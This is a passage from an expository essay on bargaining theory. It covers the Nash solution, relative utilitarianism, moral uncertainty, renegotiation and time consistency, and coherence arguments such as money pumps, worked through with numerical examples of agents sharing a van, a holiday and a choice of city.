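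Myerson's fixed weights conflict with Nash's invariance condition. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution*, seeks to avoid this conflict by replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with a condition called weak linearity and keeping Nash's other three axioms. The result is relative utilitarianism, which maximizes a sum of scaled utilities. Peitler interprets the central axiom as a form of dynamic consistency, which requires that if an arbitrator plans a solution for each problem that might arise, the expected result of the plan must solve the expected problem.

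The axiom has to be weaker than Myerson's, because relative utilitarianism is not linear in general. Suppose Ana and Ben can also share the van on Saturday, which gives (4, 1.5) in game 1 and (1.5, 4) in game 2. If they wait, Ana's best outcome in game 1 is 10 and Ben's is 2, so sharing scores 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15, while giving the van to either of them scores 1. By symmetry, they share in both games, and each expects 2.75. If they settle early, each agent's best policy is worth 6, so the two weights are equal and the van goes to whoever has the stall. Each expects 5.

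Baris describes the solution as ex ante efficient when the agents view their problem as a lottery over future problems. As the example shows, they may lose this efficiency unless they scale their utilities once, over the whole lottery. In the example, rescaling in each game gives each agent 2.75, even less than the 3.1 or so they would get by applying the Nash solution in each game. Rescaling does no harm if each agent's best outcome has the same value in every game, because the weights then never change.

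### Moral theories as bargainers

The same problem arises in the philosophical debate about moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which moral theory is correct still has to act, and the most popular proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Each theory assigns every option a number for how strongly it recommends that option, and the agent chooses the option with the highest average, weighted by their credence in each theory. This requires an exchange rate between the theories' scales, and many philosophers doubt that there is one.

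Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore an alternative that needs no exchange rate. They treat the theories as bargainers. For two theories with credences p and 1 − p, the agent should maximize

(u₁ − d₁)ᵖ(u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ.

With equal credences, this selects the same point as the ordinary Nash product. Splitting one theory into two identical copies and dividing its credence between them doesn't change the result, because exponents add when we multiply. The supporting weights are derived as before, but each is now multiplied by its theory's credence, giving p/(u₁ − d₁) and (1 − p)/(u₂ − d₂).

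The bargaining is only a metaphor, so nothing determines what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points, including the worst available result by each theory's standards, the result of following a theory picked at random, and doing nothing. If the first is the disagreement point and there are only two options, which the theories rank in opposite ways, the solution is a lottery. The option each theory ranks higher gets a probability equal to the credence in that theory, regardless of how much is at stake according to either theory.

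This leads to what they call the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny makes two independent decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate a million dollars to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a commonsense theory. On the utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, but the choice of cause matters far more. On the commonsense theory, helping the homeless is slightly better, but killing is much worse than letting die. The utilities are as follows.

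| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats these as two separate problems, the solution is to toss a coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected utilities are (0, 0). If she treats them as one problem with four options, she should let the two die and donate to reducing extinction risk, which gives (9, 9).

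Jenny's two decisions have the same structure as the games over the van, except that she is certain to face both. Each theory has a stake of 19 in one decision and 1 in the other. Bargaining over the decisions separately gives weight ratios of 19 and 1/19, so by Armstrong's theorem the combined result cannot be efficient.

In principle, Jenny should solve a single problem that includes every decision she will ever make, but nobody can do that. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable theory must therefore yield much the same choices under many different ways of dividing up an agent's decisions. The Nash solution fails this test, but maximizing expected choiceworthiness passes it, provided that the theories evaluate the issues independently of each other. If the numbers in the table are on a common scale, letting two die wins the first decision by 19 to 1 and reducing extinction risk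 wins the second by 19 to 1, whether Jenny takes the decisions together or separately.

The advantage comes from the fixed exchange rate. Some versions of the proposal set the rate using the options themselves, for example by giving each theory the same range between its best and worst option. If Jenny does this for each decision separately, both theories have a range of 1 each time, and the options tie in both decisions. If she does it for the four combinations together, the theories again have equal ranges, but (9, 9) wins easily. This version therefore has the same problem as the Nash solution. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) mentions unpublished work by Lloyd that reaches a similar conclusion. Defenders could avoid the problem by fixing the ranges over all possible options, but this requires the same kind of comprehensive list as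 a bargain over policies.

In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a second complaint, about how the Nash solution handles compromise. Suppose that James is torn between giving to the poor and giving to animal charities, and that each theory's utility is proportional to the money its cause receives. The Nash solution allows him to split the money, as many people want to do, but a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum counts as just as good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would accept the toss. They also point out that the Nash approach violates the independence axiom, but they do not treat this as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to maximizing expected choiceworthiness must violate some axiom of expected utility theory.

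In its favour, the Nash approach is less prone to fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence determines the choice because it assigns enormous stakes to it. Multiplying all of a theory's utilities by a million does not change the Nash solution, but it can change which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness. The protection is incomplete because some disagreement points put the more credible theory in a very weak bargaining position.

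The draft tentatively preferred maximizing expected choiceworthiness, at least in one version. The abstract of a later working paper, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), reached the same conclusion. The journal version, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), leaves open which approach is better.

Kaczmarek and his co-authors defend bargaining with a different disagreement point. Each theory receives a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and if bargaining fails, the agent spends each share as its theory recommends. In one of their examples, a donor has credence in both a theory that favours more births and a theory that opposes them. Without an agreement, the donor would spend half the money on fertility treatment and half on contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both theories also assign some value to malaria nets, so the Nash solution is to spend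 everything on nets.

Their answer to the problem of small worlds is that an agent's options are the plans the agent can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should, which makes the solution (9, 9). She cannot decide now on a plan for the rest of her life, so she does not have to bargain over one.

This rule for drawing the boundary is reasonable, and it answers the objection that any boundary is arbitrary. But bargaining separately can still cause losses. If Jenny makes the first decision today and only learns tomorrow that she has a million dollars to give away, she will toss a coin each time and expect (0, 0). Had she foreseen the donation, she would have got (9, 9) from the same two decisions. The rule's advice also depends on how far ahead an agent can plan, which seems irrelevant to how to balance the theories' claims.

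### What agents need to know in advance

To bargain over policies, Ana and Ben need a list of the games they may face, the probability of each game, and the utilities of its options. This requirement is demanding, though in some respects less so than it appears.

Ana and Ben can choose a policy without comparing every one, even though twenty decisions with two options each allow more than a million policies. By Armstrong's theorem, every efficient policy follows from a single ratio of weights, so they can try a ratio, find the best option in each game under it, add up the results, and adjust the ratio until the product of their gains is as large as possible. After that, they have at most some ties to settle. A merged agent can then use the ratio to make each decision separately without reducing efficiency. Only choosing the ratio requires considering all the games together, so this method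 partly meets Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's demand for one that works on small problems.

The probabilities don't always have to be precise, either. If Ana's chance of getting the stall is anywhere between 1/6 and 5/6, the Nash solution is still to give the van to whoever has the stall. Outside that range, the policy changes. If her chance is 90 per cent, Ben will probably never benefit from his side of the exchange, so the Nash solution also gives him the van in game 1 with a probability of 2/9. The ex ante utilities are then (7, 1.4).

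Suppose that they wrongly believe the chances are equal and give the van to whoever has the stall. With the true chance at 90 per cent, their ex ante utilities are (9, 1). This is still Pareto-optimal, because the first half of Armstrong's proof works for any probabilities. The mistake costs Ben 0.4 compared with the correct solution, and since waiting and tossing a coin in either game would also have given him 1.4, he would have done better not to bargain early at all. As long as the agents keep to one ratio, errors about the probabilities affect how they share the benefits but waste nothing. (This holds if they share the same beliefs, even mistaken ones. Agents with different beliefs are a harder case.)

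Games missing from the bargain are a more serious difficulty. A ratio of 1 and a ratio of 0.5 lead to the same choices in both games over the van, so Ana and Ben have no reason to argue about which to write into a trustee's instructions. But if an unexpected third game offers the options (4, 0) and (0, 3), the ratio matters. Under a ratio of 1, the trustee picks Ana's option, by 4 to 3. Under a ratio of 0.5, her option counts for only 2, so the trustee picks Ben's. The trustee will follow whichever ratio is in the instructions, although neither agent agreed to it with this game in mind. If the stakes in the third game were much larger, the choice of ratio could matter more than everything they had bargained over.

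## Renegotiation and dynamic inconsistency

Suppose the town gives Ana the stall. Under the policy that she and Ben agreed on, she gets the van on Saturday, so the utilities are (10, 0). If they bargained again now, with the van staying in the garage if they failed to agree, the Nash solution would be a coin toss, which gives (5, 1). Ben would therefore like to renegotiate.

If Ben had the stall, Ana would be the one who wanted to reopen the bargain. If both foresee that whoever misses the stall will get a new bargain, they know they will end up tossing a coin in either game. The policy is then worth no more to them than waiting, and each expects 3 instead of 5.

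The pair's choice has changed, but neither person has changed their mind. Ben always wanted the van on Saturday, and he accepted the policy for what it would give him in game 2. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it chooses a plan and later rejects it on grounds it foresaw. If we treat the pair as a single agent that always picks the Nash solution to its current problem, that agent is dynamically inconsistent, because it chooses the policy before the town decides and rejects it afterwards, whatever the town decides. A trustee who maximizes u₁ + u₂ avoids this inconsistency. In game 1 the trustee still prefers the policy, which has a sum of 10, to the coin toss, which has a sum of 6.

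### Consent and exit

Whether Ben can reopen the deal depends on what happens if Ana says no. If the policy is a binding contract, it stays in force until both agree to replace it. The disagreement point for the new talks is then (10, 0) rather than (0, 0). No arrangement for the van gives Ben more than 0 and still gives Ana 10, so she refuses.

The same is true of any efficient policy. Suppose that in one of the possible games, both agents would consent to a change because one of them would gain and the other would not lose. They could have written that change into the policy at the start, for that game alone. Since the game had a positive probability, the change would have raised one agent's ex ante utility without lowering the other's, so the original policy was not efficient. Mutual consent can therefore improve a wasteful plan but cannot overturn an efficient one. (This assumes that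 the agents agree about the probabilities. If their beliefs differ, both may expect to gain from a change.)

However, the parties to a contract can undermine its penalties by agreeing to waive them. Suppose the policy says that if either of them breaks it, nobody may use the van for a year. Once Ben has broken the policy, the penalty hurts them both, so they will both want to drop it. If he foresees this, the penalty won't deter him. A contract that relies on such penalties needs an outsider who will enforce them even when both parties object.

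Unilateral exit threatens the policy more directly. Suppose the van has two locks, Ana and Ben each hold one key, and no court will enforce the policy. After the town's decision, Ben can refuse to use his key, which moves the disagreement point back to (0, 0). If his refusal ends all talks, he gets 0, the same as under the policy in game 1, so he has no reason to refuse. If it leads to a fresh Nash bargain, he expects 1. In that case, any policy he will stick to in game 1 must give him at least 1. It must also give Ana at least 5, since she could ask for a fresh bargain too. Only (5, 1) meets both conditions, and by the same argument only (1, 5) works in game 2.

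Even the coin toss requires some commitment. If Ben loses, he is back at 0 and still has his key, so he can ask for another toss. Ana and Ben could solve both problems by giving their keys to a trustee before the town decides. The trustee can then carry out the policy without anything further from either of them.

### Does new information justify a new bargain?

Armstrong's 2010 theorem, that an efficient policy uses one ratio of weights in every game, started an argument about whether agents should stick to such a policy. Armstrong called it a cool result that consistency seemed to follow from ex ante Pareto optimality without being assumed. One critic replied that this was intuitively obvious but philosophically suspect, because the agents have learned something that suggests they no longer want their original course, so keeping to it may be a foolish consistency.

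The critic also gave a reply to this. The agents can use new information to adjust their tactics, as Ana and Ben do when they give the van to whoever has the stall, as long as they keep the same notion of fairness, which here means the ratio of weights. But this reply didn't satisfy the critic either, because people constructed fairness to help agents with different purposes cooperate. If new information makes a new bargain seem appropriate, an agent who is not allowed to make one can be left with no reason to cooperate except a promise made when the agent knew less.

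Another participant suggested splitting the ratio into two factors. One would be an exchange rate between the agents' utility scales, which would stay fairly constant. The other would be how much each agent matters in a given deal, which they could bargain over each time. Armstrong replied that agents lose utility every time they change the ratio this way, as Ana and Ben do if they toss a coin in both games.

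Others compared the problem to counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is clearly worth having before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying gets you nothing. Paying anyway is a resolute or updateless choice, which means carrying out the policy that was best ex ante even when a fresh choice would differ. Ben's position in game 1 is similar, because he gives up his chance of the van for the sake of a game that did not happen. One participant noted that two updateless agents would give the aircraft carrier in Armstrong's example to the player who has that option, even if they first met after learning which of them it was.

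Ana can tell Ben that keeping such deals is worth 5 to him and reopening them is worth 3. Ben can reply that this Saturday he gets 0 if he keeps the deal and 1 if he reopens it. Both are right, because Ana is evaluating policies and Ben is evaluating a single act. Theories of rational choice disagree about which evaluation matters.

The appeal to new information seems weaker. The policy already covers the case in which Ana gets the stall, so the town's announcement only determines which part of it applies. This fits the critic's own description of commitments as IOUs, or lottery tickets when they are conditional, that the agents trade with each other. Ben traded a claim in game 1 for a claim to the van in game 2. His ticket lost, but the trade is still valid. The case for new talks is stronger if something happens that the policy does not cover, like the unexpected third game, for which Ana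 and Ben never agreed on a ratio.

### Agreements that run over time

Mathematicians met the same difficulty in differential games, where players' choices continuously change a shared state, such as the stock of fish in a lake, and their payoffs build up over time. According to Petrosyan and Yeung's *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility*, Haurie pointed out in *A note on nonzero-sum differential games with bargaining solution* (1976) that the Nash bargaining solution is not dynamically consistent when players apply it directly to such games.

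Petrosyan and Yeung explain how this kind of agreement can break down. The players choose a plan that maximizes a weighted sum of their payoffs and gives each of them at least as much over the whole game as they would get without cooperating. But at some later moment, the rest of the plan may be worth less to a player than leaving.

Suppose Ana and Ben each earn 2 a year working alone. If they work together on a commission for one of them, that person earns 7 and the other earns nothing. They agree to do Ben's commission in the first year and Ana's in the second, so that each earns 7 in total instead of 4. After the first year, Ben can earn 2 by leaving and nothing by staying. If he leaves, Ana ends up with 2, less than the 4 she would have earned alone, and if she foresees this, she won't start. Early work on these games assumed that the players sign binding agreements. The tutorial *Time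 Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2007) rejects this assumption, citing the many disputes between spouses, business partners and countries that go to court.

Petrosyan and Yeung propose changing when the players receive their payoffs, while keeping each player's total the same. At each moment, a player receives the rate at which the value of not cooperating is falling, plus that player's total gain from the agreement spread evenly over time. Working alone is worth 4 to Ben at the start, 2 after a year and 0 at the end, so its value falls by 2 a year. His total gain is 3, or 1.5 a year. He should therefore receive 3.5 a year, and so should Ana. After the first year, staying is worth 3.5 to him and leaving is worth 2. Petrosyan and Yeung prove that with such a schedule, no player ever does better by leaving as long as the game follows the planned path.

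The schedule works only if someone can move payoffs between dates. For example, Ben could pay Ana half of what he earns in the first year, and she could do the same for him in the second. The schedule would not save the agreement about the van, because Ben's reward for signing was in game 2, which will never take place, so there is no payoff to bring forward.

Agents can also prevent an exit by changing the weights. Suppose Ana and Ben divide 100 crates of apples each year, and each has a yearly utility equal to the square root of the number of crates they receive. With equal weights, they get 50 crates each, for a utility of about 7.07. With two years left, Ben receives an offer to work elsewhere that is worth 8 a year to him, so he will stay only if the agreement gives him at least 16 over the two years. If he gets 64 crates in both years, Ana gets 36, and her total utility is 12. If they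 increased his share only in the first year, he would need about 80 crates that year, and her total would be about 11.6. Ana therefore does better if they raise Ben's weight to 4/3 of hers and keep it there for both years.

This is the usual pattern in models of limited commitment, where agents can promise each other future benefits but cannot promise to stay. An efficient plan keeps the ratio of weights constant until an agent would otherwise leave, then changes it just enough to keep that agent, and holds it there until someone else would leave. Because the weights can change, a single weighted sum cannot describe all the group's choices. But the agents change the weights only when they have to, whereas agents who apply the Nash solution to every new problem may change them each time.

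In other models, the players bargain continuously. Marín-Solano (2022), in *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency in Linear-State and Homogeneous Linear-Quadratic Cooperative Differential Games*, reviews two versions. In one, a failure to agree at any moment ends cooperation forever. Each player's weight is then

bargaining power / (value of the agreement − value of leaving),

where both values count only payoffs from that moment on. For players with equal bargaining power, these are the supporting weights of the Nash solution, except that the players recalculate them as the game goes on. By construction, nobody ever prefers to leave. The weakness of this version, as Marín-Solano notes, is that a permanent breakdown is not a credible threat if the players can simply resume talks.

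*A time consistent dynamic bargaining procedure in differential games with heterogeneous discounting* (Castañer, Marín Solano and Ribas Marí, 2021) therefore assumes that a disagreement lasts only a very short time, after which the players negotiate again. This extends a solution that Gerhard Sorger proposed in 2006 for games with separate periods. The threat is now credible, but the players lose the guarantee that came with the unrealistic threat. Marín-Solano warns that the resulting plan may leave a player with less than they would get if nobody cooperated.

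### Bargaining in steps

Agents may also renegotiate because they have found new options. Suppose Ana and Ben's feasible set is initially the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The Nash solution is (0.5, 0.5). They then discover a way to make Ana's best outcome four times as good, so the triangle now has corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1). If they had known this from the start, the Nash solution would have been (2, 0.5).

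But they already have an agreement, and it is now the disagreement point. The new frontier is u₂ = 1 − u₁/4, so they maximize

(u₁ − 0.5)(0.5 − u₁/4).

This is largest at u₁ = 1.25, which gives (1.25, 0.69). Both agents do better than under their first agreement, and the result is efficient, but Ana does worse than she would have in a single bargain and Ben does better. If they foresee the discovery, Ben will want to settle the smaller problem first and Ana will want to wait. They have to agree on an agenda before they can bargain, and the Nash conditions don't help them choose one.

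In 1977, the economist Ehud Kalai described solutions that avoid this problem. Under a proportional solution, the agents increase their gains in a fixed ratio until they reach the edge of the feasible set. With equal gains, Ana and Ben get (0.5, 0.5) in the small triangle. From there they add the same amount to both utilities until they reach the new frontier at (0.8, 0.8). If they bargain only once, over the large triangle, they reach the same point. Kalai proved that, given some milder conditions, the proportional solutions are the only ones for which bargaining in steps makes no difference.

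This consistency doesn't make the proportional solution an expected-utility maximizer. With equal gains, the solution maximizes the smaller of the two gains, so for the painting it ranks the fair coin toss strictly above giving the painting to either person. The solution also requires a common unit of utility. If we double all of Ana's utilities, equal gains in the large triangle become 8/9 each. On her old scale, Ana now gets only about 0.44, so the change of units has reduced her utility by almost half. Someone who chooses Kalai's solution to avoid disputes about the agenda must first settle how to compare the agents' utilities, a comparison that Nash's invariance condition was meant to avoid.

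A fixed weighted sum also fails Kalai's test. A trustee who maximizes u₁ + u₂ will choose (4, 0) in the large triangle, regardless of any earlier agreement. But Ben already has 0.5 from the earlier agreement and won't consent to lose it. If he is guaranteed that 0.5, the highest sum is at (2, 0.5), so the earlier agreement has changed the result. The trustee is consistent only if the agents cannot keep what they gained in earlier steps.

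### Unequal patience

So far, the agents have changed their weights because of news, outside offers or new options. A pair that keeps its weights equal can be inconsistent without any of these if one agent is more patient than the other. Suppose Ana and Ben have a fund for a joint holiday. They can take a short holiday now, with a utility of 10 for each, or wait one period for a longer one, with a utility of 13 for each. Ana multiplies utility by 0.9 for each period of delay, and Ben multiplies it by 0.5. At any date, Ana prefers to wait, because 13 × 0.9 = 11.7 is more than 10, and Ben prefers not to, because 13 × 0.5 = 6.5 is less than 10.

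They maximize the sum of their discounted utilities with equal weights. If the short holiday is available now, its sum is 20 and the long one's is 13 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 18.2, so they take the short one. If both holidays are ten periods further off, the sums are about 3.5 for the short one and 4.1 for the long one, so they plan to wait for the long one. But after ten periods they face the first choice again, and if they apply equal weights again, they abandon the plan and take the short holiday.

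Discounting causes the reversal. Ten periods before the holiday, Ben multiplies his utility from it by 0.5 ten times, so it hardly affects the sum and the pair plans almost as Ana would. When the time comes, he cares about the holiday as much as she does, and with equal weights his utility counts fully in the sum again.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that this pattern is general. If people with different discount factors get the same utility from the same consumption, any weighted sum of their utilities that gives positive weight to at least two of these discount factors is present-biased. A group that maximizes this sum favours earlier rewards when they are close and is more patient when the same choice is further away. In a large group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum discounts utility after t periods by a factor of 1/(1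 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists have used to describe impulsive individuals, although every member of this group is consistent over time.

They also prove a stronger result that does not assume a weighted sum. If a group's utility function is smooth, respects unanimous preferences between streams of consumption, and meets their definition of time consistency, it must follow the preferences of a single member. Any real compromise between agents who differ in patience therefore seems to be dynamically inconsistent.

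Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the result depends on combining several different properties under one name:

- Time consistency: if a plan is best today, the rest of it is still best tomorrow.
- Stationarity: at any one date, delaying two options by the same amount does not change which is preferred.
- Time invariance: the ranking of future options is the same at every date, measured from that date.

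Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv define time consistency more strictly, requiring both stationarity and time invariance. Their theorem rules out stationarity for a real compromise, but a group that compromises can still be time consistent in the weaker sense if it gives up time invariance.

To do so, the group carries its original weights forward. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, then after t periods her weight is proportional to 0.9ᵗ and his to 0.5ᵗ. After ten periods, her weight is about 357 times his, so the pair still prefers the longer holiday. Millner and Heal show that this is equivalent to keeping the weights constant and discounting each person's utility from the starting date. A merged agent could therefore maximize a single sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities, discounted from the day they signed, and never reverse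 its plans. The inconsistency arises only if the agents restart the discounting at each date.

Jackson and Yariv also report laboratory experiments in which subjects chose between streams of payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. About three quarters of the subjects were present-biased, and less than 2 per cent were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. Millner and Heal object that the subjects made only one-off choices and never had to decide whether to continue with an earlier plan, so such an experiment tests stationarity, not time consistency. They also point to a 2014 study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues. Adams and colleagues rejected a model in which all members of a household discount at the same rate, but found considerable support for one in which their discount rates differ and the weights change over time as consistency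 requires.

Millner and Heal defend these changing weights with a story about twins who inherit a fortune at 60. One is impatient and the other is patient, and a planner gives each of them half. Ten years later, the impatient twin has spent most of her share. A planner with time-invariant preferences would ignore the past and divide what is left equally, taking savings from the patient twin to pay for the other's "fast cars and fancy footwear". Most people would find this unfair, and a time-consistent planner would leave the savings alone. But for a country deciding how quickly to extract its oil, Millner and Heal expect something closer to time invariance, because each generation makes its own decision and earlier generations are no longer there to defend their plans. They are predicting what later generations will do, not endorsing it.

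The twins can avoid the problem because once they have divided the money, neither needs the other's cooperation. Ana and Ben cannot divide a holiday that they take together. After ten periods, Ben will want to leave at once, but the plan will require them to wait. Ana prefers to wait, so she will not consent to a change, but if Ben can withdraw from the fund, he may force a new bargain. Agents who expect this can plan for it by treating themselves at each later date as separate players with their own weights. Marín-Solano notes that such a plan is time consistent but may be inefficient, and that the agents' combined payoff can be lower than if they had not cooperated.

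## Coherence arguments applied to a merged agent

Agents who keep reopening their bargains can lose what they gained by planning. Losses of this kind are the basis of coherence arguments for the axioms of expected utility theory. The best-known form is the money pump, a series of trades in which the agent accepts each trade but ends up paying for something it could have had for free. If every agent that violates the independence axiom is vulnerable to a money pump, a merged agent that follows the Nash product can accept trades that leave both members worse off. Ana and Ben would then have a reason to appoint an expected-utility maximizer, whatever they think about fairness.

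### The premises

Suppose a group ranks B above A. It also ranks "C with probability p, otherwise A" above "C with probability p, otherwise B". The independence axiom forbids this combination. The argument imagines that chance first decides whether the group gets C, and that the group chooses between A and B if it doesn't. It needs three premises:

- One ranking: the group has a single ranking of lotteries, and it ranks plans by the lotteries they lead to.
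- Fresh choice: at each step, the group takes whichever option its ranking then puts highest.
- Separability: past events and unrealized possibilities make no difference to how the group ranks the options it still has.

Before chance decides, the group prefers the plan that ends in A. Once C is out of reach, only A and B are left, so the group takes B. The group is therefore dynamically inconsistent. In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond used premises of this kind to derive the independence axiom. He called the third consequentialism, because it makes a choice depend only on the consequences still open to the agent. An agent that accepts consequentialism and always carries out its plans must satisfy independence. If its preferences are also continuous, it must maximize expected utility.

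### The couple and the job in California

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant defended a couple who violate independence in this way. Alice and Bob are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. But they think there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job in California, which would be far better for him than either city and about as good for Alice as Boston. They will go to California if he gets the job, but Garrabrant thinks they should otherwise move to Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in the 80 per cent of cases where he gets it.

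Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following ones fit his story if the couple get (0, 0) without an agreement.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.4 | 20.16 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 9 | 18 |

Boston beats Atlanta, but Atlanta is the better fallback. With these numbers, it is the better fallback whenever the chance of California is above one in eight. (The couple are not drawing lots here. If they could, they would give Boston a two-thirds chance when California is impossible, but with California at 80 per cent they would still choose Atlanta outright as the fallback.)

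Suppose they choose the Atlanta fallback and Bob doesn't get the job. An estate agent then offers to move their contract from Atlanta to Boston for a fee that lowers each one's utility by 0.1. Boston with the fee gives (1.9, 4.9), a product of 9.31, which is more than Atlanta's 8, so they pay. From the start, this plan has expected utilities of (1.98, 8.98). Choosing the Boston fallback would have given them (2, 9) with no fee, so both are worse off.

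This trap works only on a couple who do not look ahead. If they foresee the switch, they will choose the Boston fallback at once and save the fee. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with arguments of this type. To avoid this weakness, it requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. Its money pump for independence meets this condition by charging the fee at the beginning.

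Suppose the couple already have the Atlanta fallback in place. Before they learn whether Bob got the job, the estate agent offers to make the fallback irrevocable, for a fee that lowers each one's utility by 0.1 whatever happens. If they decline and Bob doesn't get the job, they will be offered a free exchange of Atlanta for Boston. They know they would accept, so declining the first offer amounts to choosing the Boston fallback, with a product of 18. Paying the fee gives them (2.3, 8.3), with a product of 19.09, so they pay. Yet they could have kept (2.4, 8.4) by declining both offers.

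Gustafsson accepts that paying is rational given the agent's preferences, since the couple cannot rely on themselves to stay with Atlanta. He objects to the preferences that make the payment necessary.

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish three ways of making such choices. A myopic agent always starts on the course that looks best at the time, without considering whether it will stay on it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. A resolute agent carries out the plan that was best at the start. The couple's expected utilities depend on which kind of agent they are.

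| How the couple choose | Fee for switching late | Fee for locking in early |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | (1.98, 8.98) | (2, 9) |
| Sophisticated | (2, 9) | (2.3, 8.3) |
| Resolute | (2.4, 8.4) | (2.4, 8.4) |

Only the myopic couple pays the late fee, and only the sophisticated couple pays the early one. A sophisticated couple also has a reason to avoid free information, which an expected-utility maximizer choosing alone never has. If they must sign a binding contract before they hear about the job, they can secure a product of 20.16, but if they can wait for the news, they will end up with 18.

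### Who agrees to the trades

In both money pumps, one member of the couple would object to the trade. The late switch takes Alice from 4 to 1.9. The early contract gives Bob 8.3, when he would otherwise expect 9. The couple accept these trades only because the product, still measured from (0, 0), goes up.

If both agents had to agree to every trade, no series of trades could leave either worse off, because each would agree only when a trade raised their own expected utility, given what they knew at the time.

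Two people are therefore safe while they keep their vetoes, but at risk if they hand everything over to a merged agent that ranks options by the Nash product, applies the ranking anew at each step, and has nobody to stop it. Ana and Ben were thinking of building this kind of agent, so the argument applies to their plans.

### Sticking to the plan

One reply is to reject fresh choice. In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice as rational, partly on practical grounds. In the table, the resolute couple do better by the couple's own ranking than the other two, with either fee.

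In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejects separability instead. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Before the toss, Benjamin gets her to confirm in writing that she prefers a toss to giving the treat to Abigail. When he loses, he shows her the statement and asks her to toss again, but she refuses because he has had his chance.

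The mother is consistent, because giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss differs from giving it to her without one, and the written statement was about giving it without a toss. On Machina's view, a risk that someone has borne can still matter to what they should do next, even though it is over. Epstein and Segal defended fair lotteries in a similar way.

To explain why an unrealized chance should matter, Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that chances have diminishing marginal value, so a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself. Someone who values chances this way has a reason to spread them evenly, and may rationally take into account who has already had a chance. This could justify the mother's choice, but it fits Alice and Bob less well. They are expected-utility maximizers, so to each of them a 50% chance of a city is worth exactly half as much as the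 city. They depart from this only in the formula they use as a couple, which still needs its own justification.

Garrabrant replies that the couple are updateless. When they learn that California is impossible, they still take into account that it was once possible. Bob would have done very well in the cases that did not occur, and the couple still count this as a benefit to him when they move to Atlanta. They don't want to switch to Boston, so they refuse to pay for it.

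Garrabrant takes this further than McClennen does. Suppose Bob already had the job and the couple had never compared the two cities, and then the money for the job disappears. Garrabrant thinks they might still move to Atlanta, because they would have agreed to do so had they considered the possibility in advance. They have no earlier plan to be resolute about, so they must work out what they would have agreed, and the answer depends on the date they imagine. They should choose Atlanta if they go back to a week when California had an 80 per cent chance, but Boston if they go back to a year when its chance was 5 per cent. A couple who signed an agreement can use the date of signing, but a couple who only imagine one have to pick a date, and updatelessness alone does not determine which.

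Some of Garrabrant's critics thought that the couple did not need to violate independence. One proposed including the missed job in the description of the outcome, so that Atlanta after a failed application is a different outcome from Atlanta without one.

Another suggested that Bob should insure Alice. Suppose Bob can always give up one unit of utility to give Alice one. The plan with the Boston fallback has a total expected utility of 11, compared with 10.8 for the plan with Atlanta. With suitable transfers, the couple could have (2.5, 8.5), which is better for both than (2.4, 8.4). Garrabrant accepted that if people can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum at that rate and compensate each other afterwards. He had chosen a large, lifelong decision so that efficient compensation would not obviously be possible.

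### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects all of them as answers to money pumps. His objections are strong when the agent is a single person, but some are weaker when the agent is a couple.

In the simplest version, the agent follows its plan although it now prefers not to. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences should already include everything it cares about. But once the job has fallen through, only Bob prefers Boston. The couple prefer it only if they apply the Nash product again, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, and they may have agreed to use it only once, to choose a policy. In that case, moving to Atlanta doesn't go against any preference they have as a couple.

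In another version, the agent cares about keeping to its plan and counts doing so as part of the outcome. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. This seems right for someone who planned alone. But Alice would have preferred Atlanta, and she agreed to go to California, where she gets 2, in exchange for Atlanta if the job fell through. This gives her a claim against Bob that a person's earlier self does not have against their later self.

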